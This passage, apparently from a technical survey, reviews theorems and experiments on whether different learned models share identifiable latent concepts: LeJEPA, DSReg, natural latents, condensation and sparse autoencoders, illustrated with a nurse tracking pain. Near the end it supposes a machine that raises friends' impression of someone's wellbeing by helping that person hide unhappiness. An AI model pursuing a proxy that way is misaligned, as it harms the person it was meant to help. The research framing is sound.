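The unused part of the representation can be anything. In one example from Marconato and colleagues, three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first entry is always 1, so the first number in f(x) adds the same amount to every token's score, and the softmax cancels it. Adding a cosine wave to that number therefore leaves every prediction unchanged, even though no matrix maps the old representation to the new one. Similarly, if a third number in the nurse's model recorded the patient's fear and no next word depended on it, an equivalent model could scramble that number or omit it. A designer who found fear in the last layer of one model could not count on finding it in the last layer of another.

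Their main theorem is about questions that a model can answer. Take a text s and append a question q, such as whether the text is in English. The model represents the question linearly if, in the directions that matter for the answer,

f(s followed by q) = B f(s) + b

for every text s, with one matrix B and one vector b. A weighted sum of the numbers in f(s) then gives the log-odds of "yes" against "no" before anyone asks the question. If this property involves only directions that the predictions use, then either every model with the same predictions has it or none does. When the diversity condition holds, the predictions use every direction, so this requirement is always met.

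This guarantee is useful to someone who wants to point at a concept, because a successful linear probe is not an accident of one training run. But the probe predicts the model's answer to "Is the patient in pain?", and when that answer is wrong, every equivalent model gives the same wrong answer. It is also unclear how many questions real models represent linearly in the last layer. Marconato and colleagues cite evidence of this linearity from hidden layers, which their theorem does not cover.

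Equivalent models need not fully share some well-known regularities. In many language models, the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest". In the part of the vectors that affects predictions, parallel differences mean that the log-odds of the two pairs are proportional after every passage, so all equivalent models share the pattern. In the rest of the vectors, the pattern can hold in one model and fail in an equivalent one. Yet researchers regularly see parallel differences when they plot the full vectors. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold in these models, or that training favours some equivalent models over others.

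Two models trained on the same text will usually differ a little in their predictions, so exact equality is an idealisation. They differ because a model of fixed width may be unable to match the distribution of real text, and a softmax never assigns a probability of zero, even to sequences of words that never occur.

### Predicting a representation instead of a word

Some world models predict their own representation of the next observation rather than the observation. They don't have to predict every pixel of a video, but this allows a trivial solution in which the encoder maps every observation to the same vector, making predictions perfect. LeJEPA, a training method for such models, prevents this by forcing the representations to follow a standard Gaussian distribution. It also pulls together the representations of related observations, such as two consecutive frames. This version involves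 no actions.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, ask when this procedure recovers the hidden state of the world. In their basic setting, the N latent variables z are independent standard Gaussians, and each changes over time according to

next z = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where ρ is between 0 and 1 and the noise is standard Gaussian. Let h(z) be the representation of a state z, after the world has turned z into an observation and the encoder has processed it. The encoder has as many outputs as there are latent variables. If the representations are exactly Gaussian, the average squared distance between h(z) and h(next z) is at least 2(1 − ρ)N. It reaches this minimum only when h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

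As in the result about controlled world models, the proof relies on the fact that nonlinear functions of the state are less predictable than linear ones. It splits each component of h into linear, quadratic, cubic and higher parts, whose correlations from one moment to the next are ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on. Training therefore removes every part except the linear one.

This rules out the false solutions that rotate each patient's representation by an angle that depends on the patient's distance from the average. These solutions satisfy the Gaussian condition perfectly, but when a patient's distance changes slightly from one hour to the next, the angle changes too, which moves the representations for the two hours further apart. Klindt and colleagues used a spiral of this kind as a mixing function. The observations were already Gaussian, so an encoder could have satisfied the Gaussian condition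 by copying them. Training instead untwisted the spiral, up to a rotation.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose the latent variables are independent, their distribution stays the same over time, and each changes by a predictable amount plus independent noise. If the best uncorrelated representations with unit variance are always linear in the latent variables, then the variables must be Gaussian. With other distributions, the function of pain that changes most slowly is a stretched version of pain. For example, if pain drifted at random between a floor and a ceiling and spent equal time at every level, the slowest function would be a sine curve that compresses both ends of the scale. A designer could still tell more pain from less, but the scale would be uneven. Klindt and colleagues checked their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, taking some standard background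 results as given.

In simulations that met the assumptions and had 2 to 2,048 latent variables, a linear readout recovered the variables with an R² (the share of variance explained) above 0.999. With 4,096 variables, R² fell to 0.66, but it rose to 0.9994 when the team processed 1,024 examples at a time instead of 256. The encoder had the same type of architecture as the mixing function, so these tests show that training can find the solution when the network is well suited to it. When the team varied the shape of the latent distribution, linear recovery was best for the Gaussian.

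Results were weaker on images of a simulated arm with two joints. R² reached 0.95 when the joint angles followed the Gaussian process above, but when a controller pursuing goals moved the arm, the angles explained at most half of the variance in the representation. At the best spacing between frames, a linear readout still recovered the two angles with an R² of 0.80 and 0.78. The controller's movements broke several assumptions at once, since the angles were not Gaussian and the joints moved at different speeds. A ward's records probably resemble the controller's data more than the random process, because nurses act to reduce pain rather than letting it drift.

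When the encoder had fewer outputs than the eight true latent variables, it kept some directions of the latent space almost intact and lost the others. An encoder with too few outputs might therefore represent fatigue well and pain hardly at all. Nobody knows what determines which directions an encoder keeps.

The requirement that the latent variables be Gaussian is specific to this kind of objective. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching*, Mikulasch and Zenke (2026) study models that learn a predictor along with the encoder. They assume Gaussian prediction errors with the same covariance everywhere, but leave the overall distribution of the latent variables free. The encoder must map different observations to different representations, and the predictions must cover the latent space. The best model then recovers the latent variables up to an invertible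 matrix and a constant shift, even if the predictor is nonlinear. Stretching the latent space unevenly would make the errors larger in some places than in others, violating the assumption of equal covariance.

Mikulasch and Zenke tested this on images of a moving dot with nonlinear dynamics, and the model encoded the dot's position linearly with an R² of 0.94. Blocking the training signal from flowing through the prediction target, a popular shortcut, gave only approximate recovery in this task. For pain, the question is whether an hour's unpredictable change is about as large for patients in severe pain as for those in mild pain.

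LeJEPA and linear ICA solve different problems, so LeJEPA can rely on a Gaussian assumption even though linear ICA fails when more than one source is Gaussian. Linear ICA finds the sources' axes when the mixing is already known to be linear, whereas LeJEPA uses the Gaussian assumption, together with changes over time, to undo unknown nonlinear mixing. It recovers the latent variables only up to a rotation, the same ambiguity that Gaussian sources leave in linear ICA. Klindt and colleagues show that a rotation does no harm to planning if it leaves the cost function unchanged, but it would change a cost function that depends on one patient's pain.

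### Finding the axes of Gaussian variables

No test of the latent variables' distribution can detect the rotation that LeJEPA leaves undetermined. In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) instead look at which observations each latent variable affects, a set they call the variable's footprint. Mixing two variables by rotation usually gives each the combined footprint of both, so the true variables should have the fewest connections to the observations.

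Their method works on an encoder that has already finished training:

1. Choose many sample points, and near each one fit a linear regression of the observations on the representation. This estimates how much each observation changes with each learned variable.
2. Search for the rotation that makes the average total size of these effects as small as possible, ignoring their signs. This stands in for counting the nonzero effects, which is harder to optimise.
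3. Apply the rotation to the representation.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the rotation with the fewest nonzero effects recovers every latent variable, up to order and sign. The proof assumes that LeJEPA has recovered the latent variables up to a rotation, that no two variables have the same footprint, and that the effects on an observation do not stay in fixed proportion to one another.

Pain and fatigue fail the footprint condition on the original ward, where both affect complaints and time in bed. If the nurse also records grimacing, which depends only on pain, the footprints differ, but in the linear ward this is still not enough to identify the true variables. They have five connections to the observations, and so do the rotated variables u₁ and u₂, because complaints depend only on u₁, while time in bed and grimacing depend on both. The tie is possible because pain always affects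 complaints exactly twice as much as fatigue does, so a single rotation can remove one connection for every patient. If these proportions varied from patient to patient, for both complaints and time in bed, u₁ and u₂ would have six connections and the true variables would be the unique choice. Nonlinear mixing therefore helps here, once LeJEPA has dealt with the difficulty it creates.

The footprint condition is weaker than the earlier assumptions about sparse connections. Those assumptions failed if a patient's general health affected every symptom that pain affects. DSReg needs only one symptom that health affects and pain does not. The independence assumption is a bigger obstacle. DSReg searches among rotations, which turn uncorrelated variables into other uncorrelated variables, so it cannot return both pain and fatigue if pain causes some of the fatigue.

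Zheng and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on images from several simulated environments. It recovered the variables almost perfectly when their footprints differed, even by a single observation. When two variables had identical footprints, it recovered them as a pair but could not separate them. Rotations chosen from the latent variables alone, including one chosen by linear ICA, left the variables mixed. On encoders trained from pixels, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. It also improved performance on six tasks that depend on using a few variables at a time, such as editing one property of a scene.

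All of these environments are simulated or rendered, and in most of them the researchers chose the latent variables, so there is a definite list to recover. In data from a real hospital ward, the variable with the smallest footprint might be soreness in one knee rather than pain.

### When predictions are almost equal

Real models only approximate each other's predictions. The standard measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages log p(y | x) − log p′(y | x) over passages x and over tokens y sampled from the first model, p. It is zero only when the predictions are identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the two models' representations can be far from linearly related even when this divergence is arbitrarily small but not zero.

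The construction rearranges clusters. A small version uses four words, "groans", "grimaces", "yawns" and "dozes", and represents each passage with two numbers. The words' vectors are evenly spaced around a circle, in that order. For each passage, one word is by far the most likely, and the passage's representation points in the same direction as that word's vector. The second model is the same except that the vectors for "grimaces" and "yawns" have swapped places, along with the representations of the passages that lead to them.

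With representations of length 1 and word vectors of length 10, both models give the expected word a probability of about 99.99%. They disagree only about which of the other three words is the least likely. The divergence is about 0.00045. Doubling the length of the word vectors reduces it to about 0.00000004 without changing the representations of the passages.

In the first model, a straight line separates the two words for pain from the two words for tiredness. In the second, "groans" and "grimaces" are on opposite sides of the circle with the tired words between them, so no straight line separates the two pairs. A linear probe for pain would work perfectly in the first model and fail in the second. The all-or-none theorem rules this out when two models' predictions are exactly equal, but here they are only almost equal.

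Nielsen and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation. As they increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the two models' representations stayed at or below 0.001. So a low training loss does not guarantee similar representations either. If every input in the data has one correct label, both models can come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss.

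To see whether this happens in practice, they trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each classifier had to represent an image with only two numbers. The cluster of trucks was between automobiles and ships in one run, and between automobiles and horses in another. The two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, and the average correlation between their representations was 0.55.

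This shows that models with similar accuracy can have different representations. It is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions also force ten clusters into a ring, where their order matters a lot. With hundreds of dimensions, many more clusters can be neighbours at once, so training may be less likely to settle on different arrangements.

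The divergence stays small despite the rearrangement because it gives almost no weight to improbable labels. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define another distance, based on log probabilities. For each label, they divide each model's log probabilities by how much the label's log-odds vary across inputs, subtract one model's results from the other's, and measure how much the difference varies. The distance is the largest of these values, the corresponding values for each input, and two terms with a small weight. Lengthening the word vectors in the four-word example doubles all the log-odds, but the division cancels this, so the distance stays large. In the simulation, it remained at about 1.32 while the divergence fell almost to zero.

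If this distance is small enough, two models are guaranteed to have similar representations. When it is at most ε, the dissimilarity of their representations, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions in the representation. The dissimilarity measure first converts each representation to log-odds, so linearly equivalent models get the same score. The bound is informative only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for two dimensions but about 0.00065 for the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. The comparison also has to include every label but one, which for a language model means nearly the whole vocabulary. The CIFAR-10 classifiers, at a distance of about 1.55, were far outside the range where the bound is informative.

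Trained networks may still be more alike than these bounds require. On a simple classification task with two-dimensional inputs, Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units per layer. The wider networks were closer to one another in the new distance and had more similar representations. The theory does not predict this, so the likely cause is a bias in how large networks learn. Designers who rely on this tendency have no guarantee that it will hold.

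LeJEPA is more robust to imperfect training, as long as its assumptions about the world hold. Klindt and colleagues prove that if the loss exceeds its minimum by δ and the representation has exactly the right covariance, then the squared error in the recovered variables, after the best rotation, is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)). Suppose δ is 0.009 and the latent variables are pain and fatigue, with a total variance of 2. The error is then at most about 0.05 when ρ is 0.9, but the bound rises to 0.66 when ρ is 0.99, because even nonlinear features of a slowly changing state are almost perfectly predictable.

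## When two accurate models must share a concept

LeJEPA's guarantee, like most earlier ones, assumes that the world has a definite list of latent variables for a model to recover. Two recent theories drop this assumption. They concern which latent variables two models must share if they make the same predictions.

### Mediators and redundant variables

The first theory comes from Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025), which splits the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. A latent variable mediates between the parts if they are independent given its value. It is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that someone who sees only X₁ and someone who sees only X₂ always calculate the same value. A natural latent meets both conditions.

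Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either of two chunks of the gas that are not too close together, so temperature is almost redundant. It also mediates, because once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other. Many variables meet only one of these conditions. A complete list of the molecules in the first chunk mediates, but it isn't redundant because nobody could work it out from the second chunk. Whether the gas is warmer than 20 degrees is redundant, but it doesn't mediate because the chunks are still related through the exact temperature.

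The central theorem is that any mediator M determines any redundant variable R. With two parts, the proof is short:

1. Because R is redundant, R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.
2. Fix the value of M. X₁ and X₂ are now independent, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂).
3. These two quantities are also always equal. Independent quantities can only be equal every time if they are constant.
4. R therefore has just one possible value for each value of M, which makes it a function of M.

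Every mediator therefore contains at least as much information as a natural latent, and a natural latent determines every redundant variable. Two natural latents for the same parts determine each other, so they can differ only by a relabelling, such as the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit or a more complicated one.

The theorem tolerates errors in both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell measure these errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. In one example, they consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is unknown, with every bias equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first batch's majority side, the one that came up more often, is nearly redundant because the second batch usually has the same majority side. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's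 majority side. Most of this uncertainty comes from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of one half, where the majority side is hard to predict.

The theorem then implies that the uncertainty about the winner, given the bias, is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still useful.

### What the guarantee requires

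Suppose the nurse has a concept that mediates between two parts of the ward's records, and wants it to be a function of the machine's latent variable, whichever mediator the machine has learned. Wentworth and Lorell prove that this is guaranteed exactly when the nurse's concept is a natural latent. The theorem above shows that this condition is sufficient. To see why it is also necessary, consider that the machine could use X₁ itself as its latent variable, because X₁ trivially mediates between itself and anything else. The nurse's concept would then have to be a function of X₁. The machine could also use X₂, so the concept would have to be a function of X₂ too, and these two requirements together are redundancy. If the machine's latent variable is also natural, each is a function of the other.

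Besides mediation, the guarantee requires that the nurse and the machine assign the same probabilities to the observations in question and divide those observations into the same parts. They may disagree about other observations.

The natural latent depends on how the records are divided into parts. Suppose that pain and fatigue stay the same from Monday to Tuesday, that each day's records determine both, and that nothing else links the two days. If the parts are Monday's records and Tuesday's records, the natural latent is the pair of pain and fatigue. The rotated pair w₁ and w₂ is the same natural latent with different labels, so the ambiguity between the two pairs remains. If the nurse and the machine instead compare only grimaces on the two days, and grimacing depends only on pain, the natural latent is pain. But someone has to choose grimaces and know that they depend only on pain. In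 the earlier theorems, this kind of knowledge came from selective drugs or sparse connections.

Also, the theorem proves only that some function maps the machine's variable to pain. It could be any function, and finding it is a separate problem.

### A tiny probability and a million bits

Two trained models never make exactly the same predictions, and similar predictions do not guarantee that they share a concept. This is the main objection, and Wentworth's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) supports it with a counterexample.

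In one example, a channel carries a million bits, with X₁ as the input and X₂ as the output. The output equals the input if the channel works, and is random and unrelated to the input if the channel is broken. One agent assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, to the channel being broken, while another assigns that same probability to it working.

- When the output equals the input, the first agent's probability for that outcome is about 2⁵⁰ times the second's. When they differ, the ratio is reversed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents is therefore about 50 bits in each direction.
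- For the first agent, the input is a natural latent. It mediates exactly, and the output determines it except in the one-in-a-quadrillion case. The error is about 2⁻⁵⁰ times a million bits, or 2⁻³⁰ bits.
- For the second agent, a constant is a natural latent. A constant is always redundant, and it mediates with an error of about 2⁻³⁰ bits because the input and output are almost independent.

So the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits of information about the input, and the second agent's contains none. Lengthening the channel and lowering the probability can make both latents as close to natural as you like, while the gap between them grows exponentially compared with the divergence.

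Readers of the post disagreed about whether this is a defect. One commenter argued that a small amount of evidence should sometimes change the concepts people use, as when a clever experiment settles a dispute between two theories of the brain. Another pointed out that the two agents live in very different worlds, and doubted that models trained on slightly different data would differ in this way. The second commenter seems right about the channel, since 50 bits is overwhelming evidence in ordinary life. But spread over two million bits of input and output, 50 bits is only 0.000025 bits per bit, so comparing the two agents by average loss would show almost no difference. Nielsen and colleagues' rearranged clusters are a related warning, with a much smaller divergence.

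The post offers a partial repair. Each agent draws a new input from its own distribution of inputs given the actual output, and a new output from its own distribution of outputs given the actual input. Together, the two draws are its latent variable. The agent who trusts the channel almost always draws copies of the real message, while the other almost always draws noise. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in what they contain, but the agents now roughly agree on what each value would imply about the channel, with an average disagreement of around 100 bits.

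The repair works in general, but the bound is weak. If there are n parts, the average divergence between what the two agents infer from a value is at most n + 1 times the divergence between their predictions. The parts contribute that divergence once, and each resampled copy can add at most the same amount. For the channel, the bound is 150 bits. The bound gets looser as n grows, which is a reason to divide the world into a few large parts.

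The repaired agreement is weaker than the original for someone trying to point at pain. The nurse and the machine could agree on which value of a variable would mean severe pain, even if one of them gives that value a very low probability.

### What approximate concepts cost

Exact natural latents are rare even when two models' predictions agree perfectly. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) explains why, using two quantities from 1970s information theory. Gács and Körner measured the information in the largest variable that two observers can each compute with certainty from their own data. Wyner measured the information in the simplest variable that fully explains the correlation between the two observers' data. An exact natural latent exists only if the two amounts are equal.

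A little noise can eliminate a shared variable while leaving most of the shared information. Suppose that two nurses each record whether a patient is in pain, that half of all patients are, and that the two records always match. The records then share one bit of information per patient. If 1% of the second nurse's entries are replaced with coin tosses, the records still share 0.955 bits per patient, but the nurses can no longer each compute an informative variable from their own records and be guaranteed to agree.

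The theory therefore has to rely on approximation, and *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates what that costs. It measures redundancy by a remainder, which is the information that one part still provides about the concept after you have seen the other part. For any latent variable, whatever the distribution,

sum of the two remainders = (information in the latent about both parts) − (information the parts share) + (mediation error).

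A concept that explains the correlation completely therefore has a positive remainder whenever it has to contain more information than the parts share. For two Gaussian parts with correlation ρ, the post finds the best possible trade-off. If the concept leaves a correlation of r unexplained, then

mediation error = −½ log₂(1 − r²)
smallest remainder for each part = ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)].

Complaints and time in bed have a correlation of 4/5 on the original ward, so the formulas apply with ρ = 0.8. The two observations share 0.74 bits. A concept that explains all of this (r = 0) has a remainder of 0.42 bits for each observation. If we allow both errors, the best we can do is 0.16 bits of each. The concept that achieves this is also the wrong one for the nurse. It is a noisy version of pain plus fatigue, because the two observations overlap most in how unwell the patient is overall.

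As the parts become more alike and ρ approaches 1, the remainder rises toward half a bit, but it is zero when the parts are identical. The post shows that this also happens with non-Gaussian variables. If two people each roll the same biased die many times and keep separate records, the second record doubles the first person's data and so halves the variance of their estimate of the bias. This provides half a bit of information, however many rolls they already had.

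The missing half bit is a smaller problem than it first appears for Wentworth and Lorell, who use the bias of a die as an example of an approximate natural latent. With more rolls, the half bit concerns ever finer digits of the bias. Coarse concepts leave much less uncertainty. In the coin example, the uncertainty about the winning side falls from 0.058 bits with 1,000 flips per batch to about 0.006 with 100,000. Two models can probably share temperature to the nearest degree, or whether pain is severe, more easily than an exact value, except in cases close to the boundary.

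Another result in the same series covers observations that share several features. According to *Introduction Gaussian Natural Latents*, the best shared concept reduces every strong correlation to the same leftover level and contains nothing about features whose correlation is already below that level. Suppose the correlation between Monday's and Tuesday's records is 0.9 for how unwell a patient is overall, and 0.3 for whether pain exceeds fatigue. A concept that may leave 0.19 bits unexplained reduces the first correlation to 0.4 and contains nothing about the second. Two models could share that concept, and no one could determine from it whether the patient was in pain or just tired.

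The series concedes that the real world isn't even approximately Gaussian, so these numbers are a guide at best. The sum rule holds regardless.

### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable, but a world model has many variables about different things. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, deals with whole systems of latent variables. Abram Demski explains it in a review titled *Condensation* (2025) by imagining an information desk. The clerks keep their knowledge in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to keep the pile as light as possible for every combination of questions. Information that two answers share should go in one notebook with both tags, because otherwise a clerk who needed both answers would carry it twice.

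In the probabilistic version, the questions are a set of given variables and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent variable has a scope, the set of given variables that it helps to reconstruct. The latent variables whose scope includes a given variable must be enough to reconstruct it completely. For a set S of given variables, the conditioned score is

score(S) = ∑ H(Y_A | latent variables with larger scopes that contain A),

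where the sum covers every scope A that overlaps S, Y_A is the latent variable with that scope, and H is entropy in bits. Conditioning on the larger scopes reflects the fact that a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always has the more general ones to hand. The score can never be lower than the entropy of the variables in S. A perfect condensation reaches this minimum for every S.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A coin toss picks animals or tools as the topic. A separate coin toss for each word then picks one of two words from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". That makes four bits in all, one for the topic and one for each word.

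| Where the topic is stored | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately with each word | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Once, with all three words as its scope | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Once for words 2 and 3, and again with word 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

All three arrangements describe the same data perfectly. Only the second is a perfect condensation, because it stores the topic once and with the right scope.

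A larger example shows how models that could make identical predictions can score differently. A program scatters 36 points on a plane in four clusters. The clusters form two groups whose members lie near each other, and all four have the same shape, which the program picks from three options. One model predicts the points in sequence, each from all the earlier ones. It scores perfectly on a question about the first few points but badly on one about the last few, because answering that requires all the earlier points. Another model feeds a single random vector through a neural network to produce all the points at once. It scores well only on questions about all 36. A third has a variable for the shared shape, one for the centre of each group and one for the centre of each cluster, and stores the remaining noise separately for each point. It scores well on most questions, but not perfectly,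 because one point only roughly indicates where its cluster's centre is.

Perfect condensation requires every latent variable to be a function of each single given variable in its scope, which is the redundancy condition again. It also requires that, once we know the latent variables with larger scopes containing its own, each latent variable be independent of the rest of the system, except for latent variables with smaller scopes inside its own. Demski warns that some data have no condensation that is even approximately perfect.

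Eisenstat's agreement theorem shows how two perfect condensations of the same given variables must match. For any scope, the latent variables in either model whose scopes equal or contain that scope together determine the other model's latent variable with that scope. An approximate version covers condensations whose scores are good but not perfect.

The theorem matches collections of variables, so it doesn't settle what each variable means alone. Suppose a patient's general health affects everything in the records, while pain affects only complaints and grimacing. In one model, the variable with the smaller scope could store pain itself. In another, it could store pain minus the amount you would expect given the patient's health. Both models get the same score, because health is always available too, and either variable combined with health gives the same information. A machine told to reduce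 the second variable would do nothing for patients who were in exactly as much pain as their poor health predicted. The same problem arises with e, the part of fatigue that pain doesn't explain.

Natural latents are a special case of condensation. If the natural latent Λ has a scope that includes every part, and each part Xᵢ is stored with its own scope, then the score for a set S is H(Λ) plus the sum of H(Xᵢ | Λ) for the parts in S. Mediation makes this equal to the joint entropy of Λ and those parts, and redundancy makes Λ add nothing to the entropy of the parts, so the score is at its minimum. The agreement theorem then implies that two natural latents determine each other, which Wentworth and Lorell proved directly.

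The converse is weaker. Together, all the variables in a perfect condensation that affect more than one part mediate between the parts. But one part may not be enough to determine them all, and you may need every part except one. In the three-word example, the topic is the only shared variable, so you can infer it from any word. If words 2 and 3 also shared a rhyme, word 1 would give no information about the rhyme.

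Both theories assume that the two agents already have something in common. *Condensation and Relevance* compares condensation to sorting information into droplets that answer typical questions at a glance, and two agents can be expected to form the same droplets only if they are answering the same questions. Demski is also concerned that condensation counts only the effort of fetching information and ignores the effort of computing with it. A trained network has to compute in every layer, so it might use variables that score badly under condensation.

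### One variable against several

*Research Directions in Condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) outlines, without full proofs, how the latent variables of two models should correspond when both models come close to perfect condensation. If the scopes within each model differ enough from one another, every latent variable in one model should have one counterpart in the other. If only one model meets this condition, each of its variables should correspond to a group of variables in the other. If neither does, each variable in one model should still be approximately a function of a small set of variables in the other.

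A random walk, which moves one step up or down at a time, is an example of the last case. Suppose it represents a patient's pain through the week. A model can cut the week at some moment, store the pain at that moment as a latent variable, and then cut each part in the same way. Given the pain at a cut, the pain before and after it are independent, so any choice of cuts gives a valid model. If the nurse's model cuts the week on Wednesday at noon and the machine's on Wednesday evening, no single variable in the machine's model equals the nurse's, but a few of the machine's variables from around noon give a good estimate of it.

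A designer could still tie a goal to a function of three or four variables, which is harder than tying it to one but is the same kind of task. The problem would be worse if the set of variables were no longer small, and Eisenstat's examples suggest that overlapping scales make this more likely. In a picture of a tree, measurements of a branch also help to locate the whole tree, so the scopes of the branch and tree variables overlap. Eisenstat regards such cases, including physical systems with structure at every scale, as open problems.

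### Whether trained networks agree

Neither theory proves that training produces natural latents or good condensations. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited capacity should favour the smallest mediator, and that a system that has to cope with missing inputs should favour variables that any input reveals. They also cite signs that concepts converge in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have found most of the candidate meanings already. Researchers find features in neural networks that people can interpret. Developers have successfully merged networks or grafted parts of one onto another. Huh and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that modern networks are converging on a common representation of the world.

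This evidence is fairly weak when the goal is to point at one particular concept. Developers typically merge models fine-tuned from the same original, so much of the agreement existed before fine-tuning. Networks trained on the same text may also agree because of what people write, so they could all share a variable for reported pain without having one for pain itself. Overall similarity measures can also hide the one disagreement that matters. If two representations have 100 directions each and match perfectly in 99 but not at all in the one for pain, their average canonical correlation is 0.99.

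More controlled comparisons have given mixed results. In Nielsen and colleagues' experiments, wider networks were more similar to one another, but classifiers with nearly equal losses could still arrange their classes differently.

Kirchner has begun testing condensation itself. The experiments decomposed a model's activations after it had read a short passage, using several methods, mainly a sparse autoencoder, principal component analysis (which finds the directions of greatest variation) and random directions as a control. Kirchner treated each feature as a yes-or-no concept whose scope was the set of word positions it correlated with, and scored the result against a baseline of storing every word separately.

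On artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It scored best when each concept was switched on 15% of the time, the true rate. On the openings of children's stories, the autoencoder beat principal component analysis, which beat random directions, both in a small model and in GPT-2 small. The order changed on a task where the model had to recognise a repeated word. The shared concept was a choice among 50 words, and principal component analysis described it better with a few broad distinctions than the autoencoder did with features for single words.

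No method had a real advantage on random passages from the web. Kirchner thinks this is because the given variables were positions in the passage, and nothing links the third word of a random passage to the seventh in particular. The failure illustrates how much the results depend on how the user divides the data into parts, which the theory doesn't specify.

These experiments compare ways of decomposing a network, and Kirchner says they don't test whether two good condensations agree. An obvious test would be to train two sparse autoencoders from different random seeds and compare their concepts and scopes. Such autoencoders often learn different features, so the result is hard to predict.

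### Pain, wellbeing and other valued concepts

*Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that a system pursuing human values has to build its own goals on the concepts people use to express those values, not merely track what people mean by them. This looks feasible if those concepts are natural latents. A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* described how it might work. If the human's concept is redundant and the machine's latent variable mediates, the human's concept will be a function of what the machine has learned, even when the machine collects observations the human never sees. The reader still saw a difficulty, because typical sensors often don't come close to determining the things people care about.

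Suppose a nurse records how much pain a patient reports each day. If the patient is too frightened to complain on Monday and Tuesday, the two records agree, but neither shows the pain. The natural latent they share is how much pain the patient reports. To make pain itself redundant, the nurse would need at least two separate sets of observations that fear does not affect. Facial expressions, pulse and the state of an injury might work for some kinds of pain, but would probably fail for chronic pain without a visible cause.

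Wellbeing has a deeper problem if it is made up of other things. Suppose it is the sum of health, mood, friendship and financial security, and that these are independent and equally important. Each then accounts for only a quarter of the variation in wellbeing, so none comes close to determining it. Mediation also fails, because the four components start out independent but become dependent once we know someone's wellbeing. Among people with the same total, those in better health must have less of something else, and the correlation between any two components is −1/3.

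In reality the components of wellbeing are correlated, but that doesn't make wellbeing a natural latent. A variable that explained the correlations would be whatever causes them, such as illness or poverty, and people don't care about wellbeing merely as a sign of its causes.

Dividing the world differently might work better. Suppose the parts are two friends who are asked separately how someone is doing. If both know the person well, their answers will be similar, and a rough judgment such as "badly" may be nearly redundant between them. Their shared concept is then a good candidate for a natural latent, and an accurate model of both friends would have to contain it. But this concept is only the friends' shared impression, which is wrong if the person hides their unhappiness from everyone. A machine aiming to improve that impression could do so by helping the person hide their unhappiness.

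## Looking for a concept inside one trained network

Someone who has downloaded a trained network can read every weight and calculate every activation (the numbers each layer produces for a given input). They know exactly which model makes the predictions, but they cannot determine from the weights alone which function of the activations should be called "pain".

Suppose one layer of a ward network contains the numbers a₁ = 2 × pain + fatigue and a₂ = pain + 2 × fatigue. The weights determine both numbers for every patient, so they also determine (2a₁ − a₂)/3, which is pain, and (a₁ + a₂)/(3√2), which is w₁, the measure of how unwell a patient is overall. Nothing in the network labels either as a concept. Later layers may use one combination and ignore the other, which gives some evidence about which is a concept, but a layer usually affects later computations through many combinations at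 once.

Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat the search as another latent-variable problem, in which the activations are the observations and the concepts are the latent variables behind them. Many of the earlier ambiguities then return. One of the paper's examples also applies to a neuron that fires for half of the ward's patients. Half of the patients may be in pain, with the neuron firing for exactly those patients. Alternatively, three quarters may be in pain, with the neuron firing for two thirds of them and for nobody else. Both possibilities fit how often the neuron fires. But if the neuron doesn't fire for a patient, that patient is certainly not in pain in the first case and has an even chance of being in pain in the second.

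The choice of account also changes what an edit does. To lower "the first concept" by one unit, a designer has to change the activations. If that concept is pain, a₁ falls by 2 and a₂ by 1, but if it is w₁, both fall by about 2.1.

Designers have one advantage over hospitals, since they can overwrite activations as often as they like. But the theorems about selective interventions require each intervention to affect only one concept. A designer who doesn't already know where the network represents pain can't tell which overwrites change only that concept.

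### Why sparsity allows several dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds x from it:

z = σ(Wx + b)
x̂ = Dz + b′
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z).

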